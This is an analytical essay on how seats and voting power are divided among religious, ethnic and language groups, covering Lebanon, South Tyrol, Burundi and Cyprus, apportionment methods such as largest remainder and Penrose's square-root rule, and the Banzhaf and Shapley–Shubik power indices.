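Refugees cannot vote, so citizens are the better basis for judging a parliament. On that basis, the Christian ratio is somewhere between 1.4 and 1.65. If Lebanon had kept the six-to-five split, the ratio on the 2023 estimate would be 1.79, so the move to equal halves corrected only a small part of the drift. The drift will probably continue. The Monthly projects that Christians will be 26.8% of citizens in 2081, which would raise their ratio to 1.87, though birth rates extended over 75 years are not a reliable guide.

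Emigrants still complicate any count. Citizens who move abroad stay on the electoral roll, where nobody can tell them from residents unless they register to vote overseas, according to L'Orient Today's *Mapping Lebanon I*. Politicians still argue over emigrants' votes, too. The electoral law reserves six seats for Lebanese abroad, and campaigners want them to vote for all 128 deputies instead, according to L'Orient Today's *'I don't believe in this country anymore'*.

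### Why nobody counts

Christians and Muslims each hold half the seats whatever their share of the population, so a census would not change the split. But it would give Muslim politicians an official figure to cite when demanding a new settlement, which gives Christian leaders a reason to avoid a census.

Muslim leaders also have reasons to avoid a census. Seats within the Muslim half are supposed to be proportional, so a count that showed many more Shias than Sunnis, or the reverse, would start an argument over the 27 seats each group holds. The Druze have more than one and a half times their proportional share of the Muslim seats and could lose two or three. Muslim politicians asked for the 1932 census when they expected to gain from it. Today the gains are less certain, and the leaders of every large sect already hold power under the existing seat numbers. In its policy *Census of Residents*,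 MMFD, a small secular party, accuses the political class of avoiding a count to protect itself.

The Lebanese state has not endorsed any figure for the size of each sect, but the approximate shares are known. In 2016 the interior ministry briefly published the voter lists on its website, and The Economist found that Shias were 29% of voters, Sunnis 28% and Maronites 21%. Marc Farra, who helped to build a public site from earlier lists, told The Nation that people already know roughly what the numbers are, and he doubted that publishing them changes policy.

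The political scientist Rania Maktabi, known for her widely cited 1999 study of the 1932 census, thinks the fear of a new census is "overblown". She may be right, since the list leaked in 2016 caused no crisis, but this is weak evidence because a leaked list is easier to ignore than an official census.

### The case for a number that does not move

Haber defended the equal halves to The Nation as a compromise without which "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". The security argument is that Christians know their share of the population is falling. If seats followed population, they would be agreeing to lose influence every year, and they might prefer to fight or seek a separate state while they were still strong. A fixed ratio removes the fear of losing influence this way. It should also reduce the temptation to treat births, emigration and citizenship as political weapons.

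Lebanon's record gives this argument only partial support. The earlier ratio of six Christian deputies to five Muslim ones was also fixed, and it ended in war. Citizenship remained contentious after Taif. In 1994 the government naturalised more than 150,000 people, and by The Monthly's figures nearly four in five of the new citizens and their families were Muslim. Because seats were fixed, such a decree could not reduce the number of Christian deputies, but it could change who elected them and add to the pressure to reopen the settlement.

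A fixed ratio protects a shrinking group only while the growing group accepts it, and the growing group has more reason to object each decade. An equal split is easier to defend than six to five because it does not depend on an old census, but Maktabi objects to it too. She calls the result "exclusionary stability" because it keeps the peace between sect leaders but leaves ordinary citizens unequally represented.

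### The plan to end seats by sect

The negotiators at Taif intended the equal split to be temporary. They made ending political sectarianism a national goal, to be reached in stages, and required the first parliament elected under the split to start the process. Once voters had elected a chamber without sect quotas, in which individuals would have equal weight, a new Senate would guarantee the religious communities representation and deal only with major national questions.

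None of this has happened. Voters elected the 1992 parliament by sect, as they have every parliament since, so the Senate has never been formed. The agreement set no deadline. Ending the quotas would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of the chamber, or 86 votes. Even if all 64 Muslim deputies voted for it, 22 Christians would have to join them and give up a guarantee that gains Christians perhaps 25 seats. Many Muslim deputies would hesitate too, because their parties win by controlling the seats of their own sect. The CDDRL essay also acknowledges a more respectable worry, that small communities would lose their only guarantee of a share in power.

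Lebanese voters have not had a chance since the 2022 election to elect deputies who might change this. The next election was due on 10 May 2026. On 9 March, a week after fighting resumed between Israel and Hezbollah, the Shia party and armed movement, parliament extended its own term by two years, according to AFP's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026). Lebanese media quoted in Yeniçağ's *Lübnan'da seçimlere savaş engeli* gave the vote as 76 to 41, with four abstentions. The speaker, Nabih Berri, cited the war. The Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, had proposed a six-month delay, and critics accused the larger parties of avoiding the voters, according to Outlook India's *Lebanon Extends Parliament Term by Two Years*.

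Deputies had also postponed elections in 2013, 2014 and 2017, so the chamber elected in 2009 sat until 2018. By October 2026 there was talk of a further extension to 2030, though Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu'en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or agreement behind it. Whenever the election takes place, voters will elect 64 Christians and 64 Muslims unless deputies first change the law.

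### Equal by principle or by bargain

People can support Lebanon's equal division of seats between Christians and Muslims for different reasons. One person may hold parity as a principle, believing that the two groups founded the country as equal partners and that the halves should stay equal even if Christians fell to a tenth of the population. Another may see the equal split as the result of negotiations to end a war, and could accept a split of forty and sixty in a later settlement if circumstances changed.

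Lebanon's conduct is mixed evidence that it believes in parity. When the government enlarged the chamber in 1992, it gave each faith ten of the new seats without reopening the question of the ratio, which is consistent with that belief. But the plan to abolish the quotas treats equality as temporary, whereas Belgium's Article 99 requires equal numbers with no planned end.

Sunnis and Shia each have 27 seats, as parity would require, but the constitution entitles them only to proportional shares of the Muslim half. Their seats can be equal under that rule because the two sects are about the same size. If a census showed that one had become much larger, the rule would require moving seats to it from the other. Without a census nobody can establish that, and the numbers set in 1992 remain in force, so in practice the proportional rule works as another fixed ratio.

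## Proportional seats, and why they may carry no influence

Officials in South Tyrol, a province of about half a million people in northern Italy, count the members of each recognised group roughly every ten years, and public employers share out jobs according to the result. Lebanon's leaders have avoided such a count since 1932.

### How South Tyrol counts and hires

Most people in South Tyrol speak German, because the area belonged to Austria until Italy annexed it in 1920. Under Mussolini, the state banned German-language schools, encouraged Italians to settle there, and kept speakers of German and Ladin, a small language of the Dolomite valleys, out of public office. In response, the province's 1972 autonomy statute set a quota that gives each language group public jobs, and some public funding, in proportion to its size. *Autonomy Report South Tyrol 2025* (Carlà, Engl and colleagues,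 2025) explains that the quota was meant to repair the earlier exclusion and to make people compete for jobs within their own group instead of against the others.

Employers need to know how large each group is and which group an applicant belongs to, and residents supply these facts in two separate declarations. The first is anonymous. According to a dossier by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of Italy's parliament, every Italian citizen living in the province must declare membership of the German, Italian or Ladin group, and parents answer for children under 14. People who feel they belong to none can say so, but they must still choose one to be counted with.

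The other declaration carries the person's name, and the court in Bolzano, the provincial capital, keeps it. Anyone applying for a public job under the quota relies on it. People can change it only under conditions meant to discourage declarations of convenience.

The latest count, of citizens resident on 30 September 2023, put German speakers at 68.61%, Italian speakers at 26.98% and Ladin speakers at 4.41%. Since 2011 the Italian share had risen by 0.92 percentage points, while the German share had fallen by 0.80 and the Ladin share by 0.12. Public employers in the province have about 44,000 staff, so the Italian increase amounts to about 400 more jobs for Italian speakers once hiring catches up. The shares used for the quota stay fixed until the next count.

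Each group's entitlement is the number of posts multiplied by its share. Of 100 new posts, 69 would go to German speakers, 27 to Italian speakers and 4 to Ladin speakers. With ten posts, the entitlements are 6.9, 2.7 and 0.4, which round to seven, three and none. An office that hired ten people a year and rounded each time would hire 70 German speakers, 30 Italian speakers and no Ladin speakers over a decade.

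Carrying the fractions forward solves the rounding problem. South Tyrol's "flexible proportionality" does something similar by letting one group temporarily fill more posts than its share and requiring employers to make up the difference later. The province adopted it because it could not fill some posts, but the same method would also work for rounding.

Dividing each group's share of staff at the end of 2023 by its share in the count gives these representation ratios:

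| Employer | Staff | German speakers | Italian speakers | Ladin speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public employers | 44,039 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Provincial offices | 2,763 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| Health authority | 10,391 | 0.94 | 1.22 | 0.57 |
| Municipalities | 4,745 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Road services | 467 | 1.24 | 0.33 | 1.41 |

Public employment was still far out of proportion to the population in 1975, so the quota has nearly achieved what its designers wanted. The overall figure doesn't show the large differences between employers, though. Few Italian speakers work on the roads, for example, possibly because they live mostly in the towns.

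### What critics say about the declarations

Alexander Langer, a South Tyrolean politician, complained that the system forced people into "ethnic cages". He meant families that speak more than one of the languages, whose members have never been able to declare themselves multilingual. People could later attach themselves to a group without belonging to it, partly because of such protests. The protests have since died down, but nobody knows how many people come from mixed families, because the count doesn't record them.

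Newcomers have a similar problem. Foreigners are about a tenth of residents. *Multilingualism*, published by Eurac Research, a research centre in Bolzano, describes a woman named Mariam who was not a native speaker of Italian or German and knew Ladin only by name, but still had to choose one of the three. The anonymous count excludes non-citizens, but citizens of other EU countries, long-term residents and refugees can make a named declaration. They can therefore compete for a group's posts without adding to the number of posts it gets.

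Another complaint is that people declare whichever group suits them. Gregorio Gobbi, a former official at the provincial statistics institute, argues in an interview with Carlà and colleagues that anonymity has solved this problem, since nobody can gain personally from an anonymous answer. He is right about personal gain, but a person could still answer falsely to enlarge a group's share, and could name one group in the count and another at the court without anyone being able to tell. Gobbi also thinks a sample survey would be accurate enough to work out the proportions, which would save the cost of reaching everyone who doesn't reply online.

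Most residents may care more about the practical objection. For several years the province has had trouble finding medical staff who meet both the quota and the requirement to speak two languages.

### Proportional jobs, disproportionate seats

The quota does not cover the provincial council, which voters elect by proportional representation. After the 2023 election Italian speakers held five of its 35 seats, or 14%, a representation ratio of 0.53. Low turnout among Italian-speaking voters is one cause of the shortfall. Until this year the provincial government had to reflect the same shortfall, because its make-up had to match the groups' strength in the council.

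Italy's parliament has now loosened that link. The Senate gave final approval to a reform of the autonomy statute on 13 May 2026, with 129 votes for, none against and 48 abstentions, according to the Provincia autonoma di Trento's press release *Statuto, Fugatti* (2026). Südtirol News' *Am 23. Juni tritt die Reform des Autonomiestatuts in Kraft* (2026) reports that the reform took effect on 23 June. The council may now decide, by an absolute majority of its members, to base the government's composition on the language count instead. In a government of eleven, the largest the law allows, Italian speakers' five council seats entitle them to 1.6 posts, while the language count would entitle them to three.

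Denicolo and Pallaver (2025) class this among the rules that favour the Italian group. That fairly describes its likely effect, but an absolute majority is 18 votes and Italian-speaking councillors have five, so whether they get the third post depends on the German-speaking majority.

### When the smallest group rounds to nothing

Any proportional rule has to turn fractions into whole seats. Suppose a council has fifteen seats, and groups A, B and C make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the population. The simplest method, *largest remainder*, multiplies each share by fifteen, which gives 9.00, 5.85 and 0.15. Each group gets the whole-number part of its result, so A gets nine seats, B gets five and C gets none. The one seat left over goes to B, which has the largest remainder (0.85), so the final split is 9, 6 and 0.

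C's representation ratio is 0. A single seat would raise it to 6.7, so no whole number of seats brings it near 1. Under largest remainder, C first wins a seat in a council of 42, which divides 25, 16 and 1. With 43 seats, the division becomes 26, 17 and 0, because A and B now both have larger fractional remainders than C. Mathematicians call this the Alabama paradox, after an 1880s calculation in which Alabama would have had eight seats in a US House of Representatives of 299 but seven in a House of 300.

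One correction is a guaranteed minimum. If one seat is reserved for C and the other fourteen are divided between A and B by population, the result is 8, 6 and 1. C's seat comes entirely from A, whose ratio falls to 0.89. Adding a sixteenth seat for C instead would spread the loss between the two larger groups, with ratios of 0.94 for A and 0.96 for B.

South Tyrol guarantees Ladin speakers one seat in the council if none of their candidates wins one. That seat would give them 0.65 times their proportional share, so a guaranteed minimum does not necessarily overrepresent a group.

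The other correction, *degressive proportion*, favours smaller groups over larger ones at every size. The European Parliament uses it to divide seats between countries, under rules set by the European Council (2023), which consists of the member states' leaders. Before rounding, a larger country must be entitled to more seats than a smaller one, but each of its members must represent more people. No country may have fewer than six seats or more than 96. Germany, with about 84 million people, has 96 of the 720 seats, a ratio of about 0.7. Malta has six for a little over half a million people, a ratio of about 7.

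Many allocations satisfy those conditions, which leaves room for bargaining. The European Parliament (2023) acknowledged that past allocations came from political negotiations and did not automatically meet its own principle. It wanted a permanent formula but considered one politically unviable for now. It proposed 716 seats for the 2024 election, and the national leaders then added two for France and one each for Belgium and Poland. They also asked the Parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026.

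A simple degressive formula gives every group the same small number of seats and divides the rest in proportion to population. If A, B and C each start with two seats, the other nine bring them to 7.40, 5.51 and 2.09, which round to 7, 6 and 2. In 1946 the psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed weighting groups by the square root of their population. He reasoned that a single voter's chance of deciding a vote inside a large group shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a delegate who casts the whole group's vote should have a weight proportional to that square root. For A, B and C this gives 7.7, 6.2 and 1.0, or 8, 6 and 1 after rounding. The argument assumes that voters within each group decide independently, which is doubtful where groups are divided by language or religion.

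### Burundi's two ratios

Burundi gives its Tutsi minority more than a proportional share of seats in one chamber of parliament and a nearly equal share in the other. The usual estimates, which are old, put the population at about 85% Hutu, 14% Tutsi and 1% Twa, also called Batwa. After years of civil war, the Arusha agreement of 2000 laid the basis for ethnic quotas. Hutu hold 60% and Tutsi 40% of the posts in the government, the lower chamber and the judiciary, as ConstitutionNet (2023) reported, and the army is split equally. Each province sends one Hutu and one Tutsi to the Senate.

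The 60:40 split, which does not come from a census or a formula, gives Tutsi a representation ratio of about 2.9 and Hutu about 0.7. Vandeginste and Raffoul describe the quotas as a compromise that took years of "trial and error" and long negotiations with armed Hutu groups.

Twa politicians object that the 60% and 40% shares add up to 100%. Alfred Ahingejeje, a Twa former member of the East African legislature, told VOA that this leaves his people with 0%. The Senate, however, reserves three seats for them. A merger has reduced the number of provinces to five, so the Senate now has five Hutu, five Tutsi and three Twa members, and the Twa ratio is above 20.

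Voters in the district councils chose senators under the Senate quota at the last election, in July 2025, according to International IDEA's *Burundi* (2025). Article 289 of the 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to evaluate the quotas in the executive, legislature and judiciary, and then to end or extend them. The Senate opened that evaluation on 31 July 2023. Former president Domitien Ndayizeye, a Hutu, has argued that the quotas were always meant to be temporary. The 2025 election suggests that Burundi's leaders have kept them for now, but it doesn't show whether the 60:40 rule will last.

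### Seats and the votes a body needs

None of these ratios shows how often a group gets its way, because that also depends on the decision rule. The table returns to the ten-seat council, where six seats for A and four for B are exactly proportional, and adds other divisions of the seats. Both groups vote as blocs:

| Seats (A, B) | Votes needed | What the blocs can do | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
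| 6, 4 | 6 | A passes anything alone | A has all of it |
| 6, 4 | 7 | Each can block the other | Half each |
| 5, 5 | 6 | Each can block the other | Half each |
| 7, 3 | 7 | A passes anything alone | A has all of it |
| 7, 3 | 8 | Each can block the other | Half each |

If a measure needs seven votes and each bloc votes together, A cannot pass it with its six seats alone. Proportional seats then give B's four members as much power as A's six, and parity would give B nothing more. With two blocs, the smaller has a veto if the larger falls short of the required votes, and otherwise has no power, so no number of seats gives B 40% of the power.

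Under Burundi's 2005 constitution, the lower chamber needed a two-thirds majority to pass a law, so the 40% of members who were Tutsi could block one if they voted together. The 2018 constitution kept the 60:40 split between Hutu and Tutsi members but lowered the requirement for ordinary laws to an absolute majority, which the Hutu members can reach on their own.

The effect of the corrections for small groups also depends on how the seats divide. In the fifteen-seat council, a measure needs eight votes. If A, B and C hold 8, 6 and 1 seats, A can pass anything alone, and C's guaranteed seat gives it a voice in debate but no power over the result. If they hold 7, 6 and 2, no group has a majority but any two together do, so C, with 1% of the population, has as much voting power as A, with 60%.

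### Measuring voting power with three groups

With three or more blocs, it's harder to tell from the seats alone who has power. The *Banzhaf index*, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf made well known in the 1960s, is based on every combination of blocs with enough votes to pass a measure. A bloc is critical to a combination if the measure would fail without it. A bloc's score is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all blocs.

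Take a ten-seat council in which A has 50% of the population, B has 30% and C has 20%. Proportional seats are 5, 3 and 2, and a measure needs six votes. Three combinations can pass it:

| Combination | Votes | Critical blocs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | A and B |
| A and C | 7 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 10 | A only |

When all three agree, the measure would still pass without B, with seven votes, or without C, with eight. It could not pass without A, because B and C together have only five votes, one short of the number needed. Across all winning combinations, A is critical three times, B once and C once, out of five in all. The index is therefore 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

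B has 50% more members than C, but its third seat never changes a result. The two have equal power because each can help win a vote only by siding with A.

Requiring more votes does not always protect the smallest group. Raising the requirement from six votes to seven changes nothing. At eight, A and B can pass a measure together and C's two votes never matter, so the index becomes 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. Every group has a veto only at nine or ten votes, where the index is 1/3 each. A reformer who raised the requirement from six to eight to help minorities would help B but leave C with no power.

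Another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on every order in which the blocs could join a coalition one at a time. A bloc's score is the share of those orders in which its votes complete the majority. When a majority takes six votes, A scores 2/3 and B and C score 1/6 each. A's lead differs between the two indices, but both give B and C equal scores.

### When groups do not vote as blocs

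These results assume that every member of a group votes the same way. The Banzhaf index also treats every combination of blocs as equally likely, which would be a poor description of Brussels, where some parties refuse to govern with others.

If members instead ignore their group and vote independently, each of the ten has a tenth of the voting power, so A's six members together have 60% and B's four have 40%. Proportional seats then give proportional influence, but this is also when B needs protection least, since there is no solid majority against it.

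Real groups usually fall somewhere between the two, and a little dissent can matter a lot. Suppose A has six seats, B has four, and a measure needs six votes. If A always votes as a bloc, B's seats have no influence. But suppose all of B's members oppose a measure, and each of A's members independently has a one in ten chance of opposing it too. B can then defeat the measure if at least one of A's members dissents, which happens 47% of the time.

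Rules that have the same effect when each bloc votes together can also differ when members dissent. If bloc A has six seats, bloc B has four, and a measure needs seven votes, A must win over one member of B to pass it, while B must win over three members of A. If each bloc has five seats and a measure needs six votes, each must win over one member of the other. Equal seats make B's members as able as A's to pass measures, while a high voting requirement mainly lets them block measures.

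Burundi's Senate is an extreme case of members who do not follow ethnic lines. The governing party, CNDD-FDD, won all thirteen seats in 2025, so the Hutu, Tutsi and Twa senators all belong to the same party. The opposition party UPRONA called that year's elections rigged. According to the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, ethnic quotas helped make ethnicity less important in the country's politics, but the ruling party has evaded and eroded them over time. ConstitutionNet's *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi* likewise credits the quotas with encouraging multi-ethnic parties, but finds that they did not stop the ruling party from consolidating its power. Both effects are plausible, because mixed parties make a vote along ethnic lines less likely but also mean that a Tutsi senator may owe the seat to a party that most Tutsi would not choose.

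In South Tyrol, divisions within a language group can keep it from using its veto. If most of a group's councillors believe that a bill threatens their group's equality or culture, they can ask for a separate vote by group. If the council refuses, or passes the bill against the votes of two-thirds of that group's councillors, a majority of them can challenge the law in Italy's Constitutional Court. Italian-speaking councillors have tried several times to use this power, but their parties were too divided to reach two-thirds. The veto procedure has been successfully started only twice, both times on the initiative of a Ladin councillor from the opposition, whose group was small enough to agree easily.

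## Equal persons or equal groups: the arguments

Most defenders of proportional seats start from the individual citizen. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every person counts the same when a shared body takes decisions.
2. A group's claim to seats is the sum of its members' claims.
3. So a group with twice as many members has twice the claim.
4. So each group's share of the seats should match its share of the population.

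Defenders of parity start from the group:

1. Some groups are partners to a founding agreement, or peoples with a right to govern themselves.
2. Under majority rule, the larger partner can outvote the smaller one on everything, for as long as the state lasts.
3. Partners consent to a shared government only as equals.
4. So each partner should have the same number of seats.

Both arguments conclude with how many seats each group should have, but seats may give a group no influence. Either argument could therefore be right about what people deserve and still lead to the wrong remedy.

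### Whether a group is more than its members

Supporters of parity rarely deny that persons count equally. They object to treating a group's claim as the sum of its members' claims. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka (1993), in *Group Representation in Canadian Politics*, points to Canadian election law, under which officials try to draw constituency boundaries around people who share economic, ethnic or religious interests. A royal commission defended the practice by arguing that citizens vote as members of communities as well as individuals. Kymlicka thinks the same reasoning covers groups spread across the whole country, such as women or disabled people, and he is probably right. But a defender of proportional seats can accept this argument, because Canadian constituencies should also have roughly equal populations, so a community with its own constituency still gets a voice in proportion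 to its numbers.

Quebec and Canada's Indigenous peoples are a harder case. Both regard themselves as nations that existed before Canada and claim to have kept some powers when they became part of it. If so, what Canada owes them depends on the terms of federation, and a falling birth rate doesn't change those terms.

The usual reply is that a nation matters only because it matters to the people in it. That seems true, but it doesn't quite justify proportional seats, because some people can have much more at stake than others. Suppose a law would benefit each of 60 people in group A by one unit and harm each of 40 people in group B by three. If each group voted for its own interest, a council with proportional seats would pass the law, even though it would do 120 units of harm and only 60 of good, counting everyone's interests equally.

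Defenders of proportion can answer that nobody knows how to measure such stakes, and that every group has reason to exaggerate its own. Giving each person an equal vote is crude, but a group cannot gain votes by overstating its stakes. This is a good argument for equal votes as the default. It is weaker against exceptions for a short list of subjects, such as schools and language, where everyone can see which group would bear the loss.

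Kymlicka also questions whether a proportional share is the right amount for a group that needs a hearing. In the early 1990s the National Action Committee on the Status of Women wanted half the seats in Canada's Senate for women, so that they would have a say in decisions. Kymlicka asks why that requires half the seats. For a small group, a proportional share may be too few. Indigenous people were 3.5% of Canadians, which might have brought them one or two seats, and he cites evidence that other members tend to ignore so few representatives. He thinks supporters of reserved seats must choose between proportional numbers and a threshold, meaning enough seats to present the group's views effectively. He gives no figure for the threshold, which would presumably vary with the size of the body.

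### Whether partners need equal seats

One objection to the idea of founding partners is that a founding agreement supports only what the partners agreed to, which may not be equal seats. Belgian politicians agreed on equal numbers of ministers, but the agreements that founded Cyprus gave the smaller community three ministers in ten. A simpler but weaker objection is that the people who made the agreement are dead. Every constitution binds people who never voted on it, including constitutions that divide seats by population.

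A right to self-government is an even weaker basis for parity. Kymlicka argues that it gives a group a claim to fewer seats in the common legislature. If Ottawa handed immigration policy to Quebec, federal immigration law would no longer apply there, and it would be unfair for members from Quebec to cast the deciding votes on it. He calls self-government "a right against the authority of the federal government". He does think it gives the group a claim to guaranteed places on any body that can interpret or change the division of powers, such as the Supreme Court. His argument works best for powers that a state can hand over. A state cannot divide a currency or an army in the same way, so a self-governing people still has an interest in how the common government runs them.

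Lijphart gave the classic defence of the premise about permanent minorities. He argued that majority rule is fair when today's losers can hope to win later, but that they cannot where loyalties are fixed at birth, and that shutting them out is then undemocratic as well as dangerous. The premise is true of some countries, but far from all. Belgium's quarrel over the 2027 budget, for instance, cut across the language groups. A minority that loses votes on language but wins votes on tax has a grievance about language, which a remedy confined to language would meet.

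Small groups often accept fewer seats than large ones in exchange for something else they want, such as a veto or control of their own schools. So the claim that partners consent only as equals is hard to believe if "equals" means equal seats. But small groups tend to insist on equal standing while negotiating the deal, and defenders of parity sometimes confuse this with a demand for equal seats under it.

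Some critics reject group seats of any kind. Kymlicka quotes the sociologist Nathan Glazer, who feared that if groups turned inward, Americans would have to abandon "the hope of a larger fraternity". Kymlicka replies that disadvantaged groups who ask for seats usually want to join the larger society. He concedes that claims to self-government threaten unity, but thinks governments that tried to suppress them did no better. He also thinks seats in common institutions help reconnect a self-governing people with the rest of the country.

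The German sociologist Claus Offe made the harsher charge that ethnic groups seek to exclude or absorb other groups. In *The Impact of Group Rights on Fear and Trust*, Kymlicka accepts this as a plausible description of Serbia or Rwanda in the 1990s but calls it a caricature of minority politics in the West. Cyprus at independence fell between these cases, since many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition.

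### Cyprus: seven to three, with vetoes

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a plan that the Greek and Turkish governments had negotiated in Zurich. Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot leader, became president. In the memorandum *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State*, Makarios (1963) wrote that he had objected to parts of the plan and signed it only because refusing would have had grave consequences.

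The constitution required a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president. It allotted Greek Cypriots seven of the ten ministers, 35 of the fifty seats in the House of Representatives, and 70% of posts in the public service and police, and Turkish Cypriots the rest. The army was to be 60% Greek and 40% Turkish. Makarios put the population at 81.14% Greek and 18.86% Turkish.

| Institution | Division (Greek, Turkish) | Ratio for Greek Cypriots | Ratio for Turkish Cypriots | Weight of one Turkish Cypriot against one Greek Cypriot |
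|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers, House, public service, police | 70%, 30% | 0.86 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| Army | 60%, 40% | 0.74 | 2.12 | 2.87 |

These are fixed ratios that overrepresent the smaller group without reaching parity. The two communities had equal power only in the decision rules. The president and vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security, and nobody could override a veto. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed a majority of the Greek members voting and a majority of the Turkish members voting. Makarios complained that a bill could win 42 of the 50 votes and still fail because eight Turkish members opposed it. If only three Turkish members voted, two of them could defeat it.

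Both safeguards soon produced deadlock. The ministers decided by majority to mix Greeks and Turks throughout the army, but the vice-president wanted separate units and vetoed the decision, leaving Cyprus without an effective army. By December 1961 the Turkish members were also refusing to support tax laws. Makarios wrote that they did not object to the taxes themselves and were withholding their votes over unrelated matters. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, they were protesting against the government's failure to implement the constitution, and one of their complaints was that it had not filled 30% of public posts with Turkish Cypriots. The two accounts are fairly consistent, since both describe a group using a veto on one subject as leverage on another. Makarios said the posts were unfilled because too few qualified Turkish Cypriots had applied.

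Makarios said the constitution threatened "to paralyze the State machinery", a phrase quoted in Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, and on 30 November 1963 he proposed thirteen amendments. One would have gradually brought public posts into line with population through new appointments. His reasoning was close to the argument for proportion. He held that everyone has a right of equal access to public service, and that courts could protect that right better than quotas could. If there had to be a quota, he argued, it should be fair to both communities, and one that reserved 30% of the posts for less than 19% of the people was "clearly discriminatory" against the rest.

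He had a strong case on this point. A clerk in a tax office doesn't govern on behalf of a community, so it is difficult to see why partnership between two peoples should mean passing over a better-qualified Greek Cypriot for promotion. The best defence of the quota is that Turkish Cypriots had bargained for it by giving up other demands.

Other amendments would have had far more effect. Makarios wanted to abolish the vetoes and the separate majorities, but he did not ask to change the 35 to 15 split of seats in the House. Turkish Cypriots would have kept more than one and a half times their proportional share, but the 35 Greek members voting together could have passed any ordinary law.

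Makarios argued that other safeguards were enough. The vice-president could still send laws back for reconsideration and challenge discriminatory ones in the Supreme Constitutional Court. The court consisted of a neutral president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, and one judge from each community. According to the Turkish ministry, Forsthoff resigned effective July 1963 because of a statement by Makarios. By November the court was a poor substitute for a veto, and the Turkish Cypriots had reason to doubt that Makarios would respect it.

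Their leaders rejected the amendments, saying they violated the spirit of the founding agreements, according to SigmaLive's *ON THIS DAY*. Fighting broke out in December and the shared government collapsed. SigmaLive reports that Turkish Cypriot officials withdrew from state institutions, while Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* (2026) reports that ethnic attacks forced Turkish Cypriots into enclaves.

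Cyprus, sometimes cited as proof that vetoes don't work, is weak evidence for that claim because both sides had armed groups and many people in each community had never wanted the state to last. But it does show how a broad veto invites retaliation. Once the Turkish members believed that the government was ignoring the quota, the tax vote was their most effective way to retaliate.

### What "political equality" means in the current talks

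Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup by Greek Cypriots who wanted union with Greece. Negotiators have agreed to describe the two communities in a reunited country as politically equal. UN *Security Council resolution 716 (1991)* endorses one state of "two politically equal communities" and refers to the Secretary-General's 1990 definition of political equality. That definition requires that both communities take an effective part in all the federal government's decisions, with safeguards against measures that harm either one, but it does not require equal numbers in every branch.

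Tufan Erhurman, the Turkish Cypriot leader, insists on a presidency that rotates between the communities. His undersecretary, Mehmet Dana, called this an "indispensable component" of political equality (Cyprus Mail, *Rotating presidency ‘an indispensable component of political equality’*, 2026). In October 2026 Erhurman promised to open formal negotiations immediately if the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, accepted rotation without conditions (Cyprus Mail, *Erhurman promises to start negotiations if Christodoulides accepts rotating presidency*, 2026). Christodoulides accused him of setting preconditions and wanted to leave the matter for the talks. Erhurman said the UN envoy had already told him that the Greek Cypriot side was ready to accept rotation, but that he got no answer when he asked for an explicit commitment.

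The dispute is narrower than it sounds, because neither side is asking for half of everything. Dana would leave the length of each community's term to the negotiations, so rotation need not mean equal time in office. If a Greek Cypriot served four years for every two served by a Turkish Cypriot, Turkish Cypriots would hold the office a third of the time. On the 1963 population figures, that is a representation ratio of 1.77, not far above the ratio for their old share of ministers. Dana also limits political equality to the joint exercise of a small number of shared powers.

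The Turkish side bases its case on partnership between the two communities. A legal opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs concludes from the 1959 and 1960 agreements, and from later UN resolutions, that the communities have the same political status and negotiate on an equal footing. The Security Council agrees that they negotiate as equals, but this does not settle what they should agree to. The 1960 agreements are also hard to use as support for equal seats, because they provided for a Greek Cypriot president and a government split seven to three between Greek and Turkish Cypriots.

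The leaders agreed on 9 November 2026 to open two crossing points between the two sides, according to Cyprus Mail's *‘An important step’ towards ‘the ultimate goal’, Christodoulides says of tripartite* (2026). Around the same time, Turkey's president and foreign minister spoke in favour of two separate states. Separation would be the fullest form of self-government, with no shared seats to divide. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, would host both leaders in New York on 10 December.

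### Three imagined countries

Real cases come with wars and foreign armies attached. Imagined ones make it easier to see which premise is failing.

Suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of a country's population and share a council of twenty seats. Proportional allocation gives the smaller group one seat. The idea that persons count equally is sound, but it doesn't seem to justify proportional seats, because that one member can lose every vote on whether the group's children may learn their own language at school.

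Parity gives each group ten seats. The small group's representation ratio is 10, the large group's is 0.53, and one member of the small group weighs as much as nineteen members of the large one. If its ten councillors vote together, the small group, with 5% of the people, needs only one councillor from the large group to pass a law for everyone. The premise about permanent minorities is most convincing in this country, because the small group could lose everything. But the premise that partners consent only as equals now works against parity, because the large group is a partner too and would have no reason to consent to this.

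Under parity, a group that divides in two, or that officials count as two, gains influence without gaining members. This is the *splitting problem*. If groups A and B have 60% and 40% of the population and share thirty seats, parity gives each fifteen. If B's members then fall out over religion and divide into two groups of 20%, and the council recognises all three groups, each gets ten seats. The people who used to be B now hold twenty of the thirty seats, though the population is the same and nobody has changed their mind about anything that concerns A. A could divide as well, and groups could keep dividing indefinitely.

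Proportional allocation avoids this problem, apart from rounding. A keeps eighteen seats, and B's twelve are split six and six. Rules between parity and proportion have a milder form of the problem. With Penrose's square-root weights, dividing B in two would raise its combined share of the total weight from 45% to 54%, a majority.

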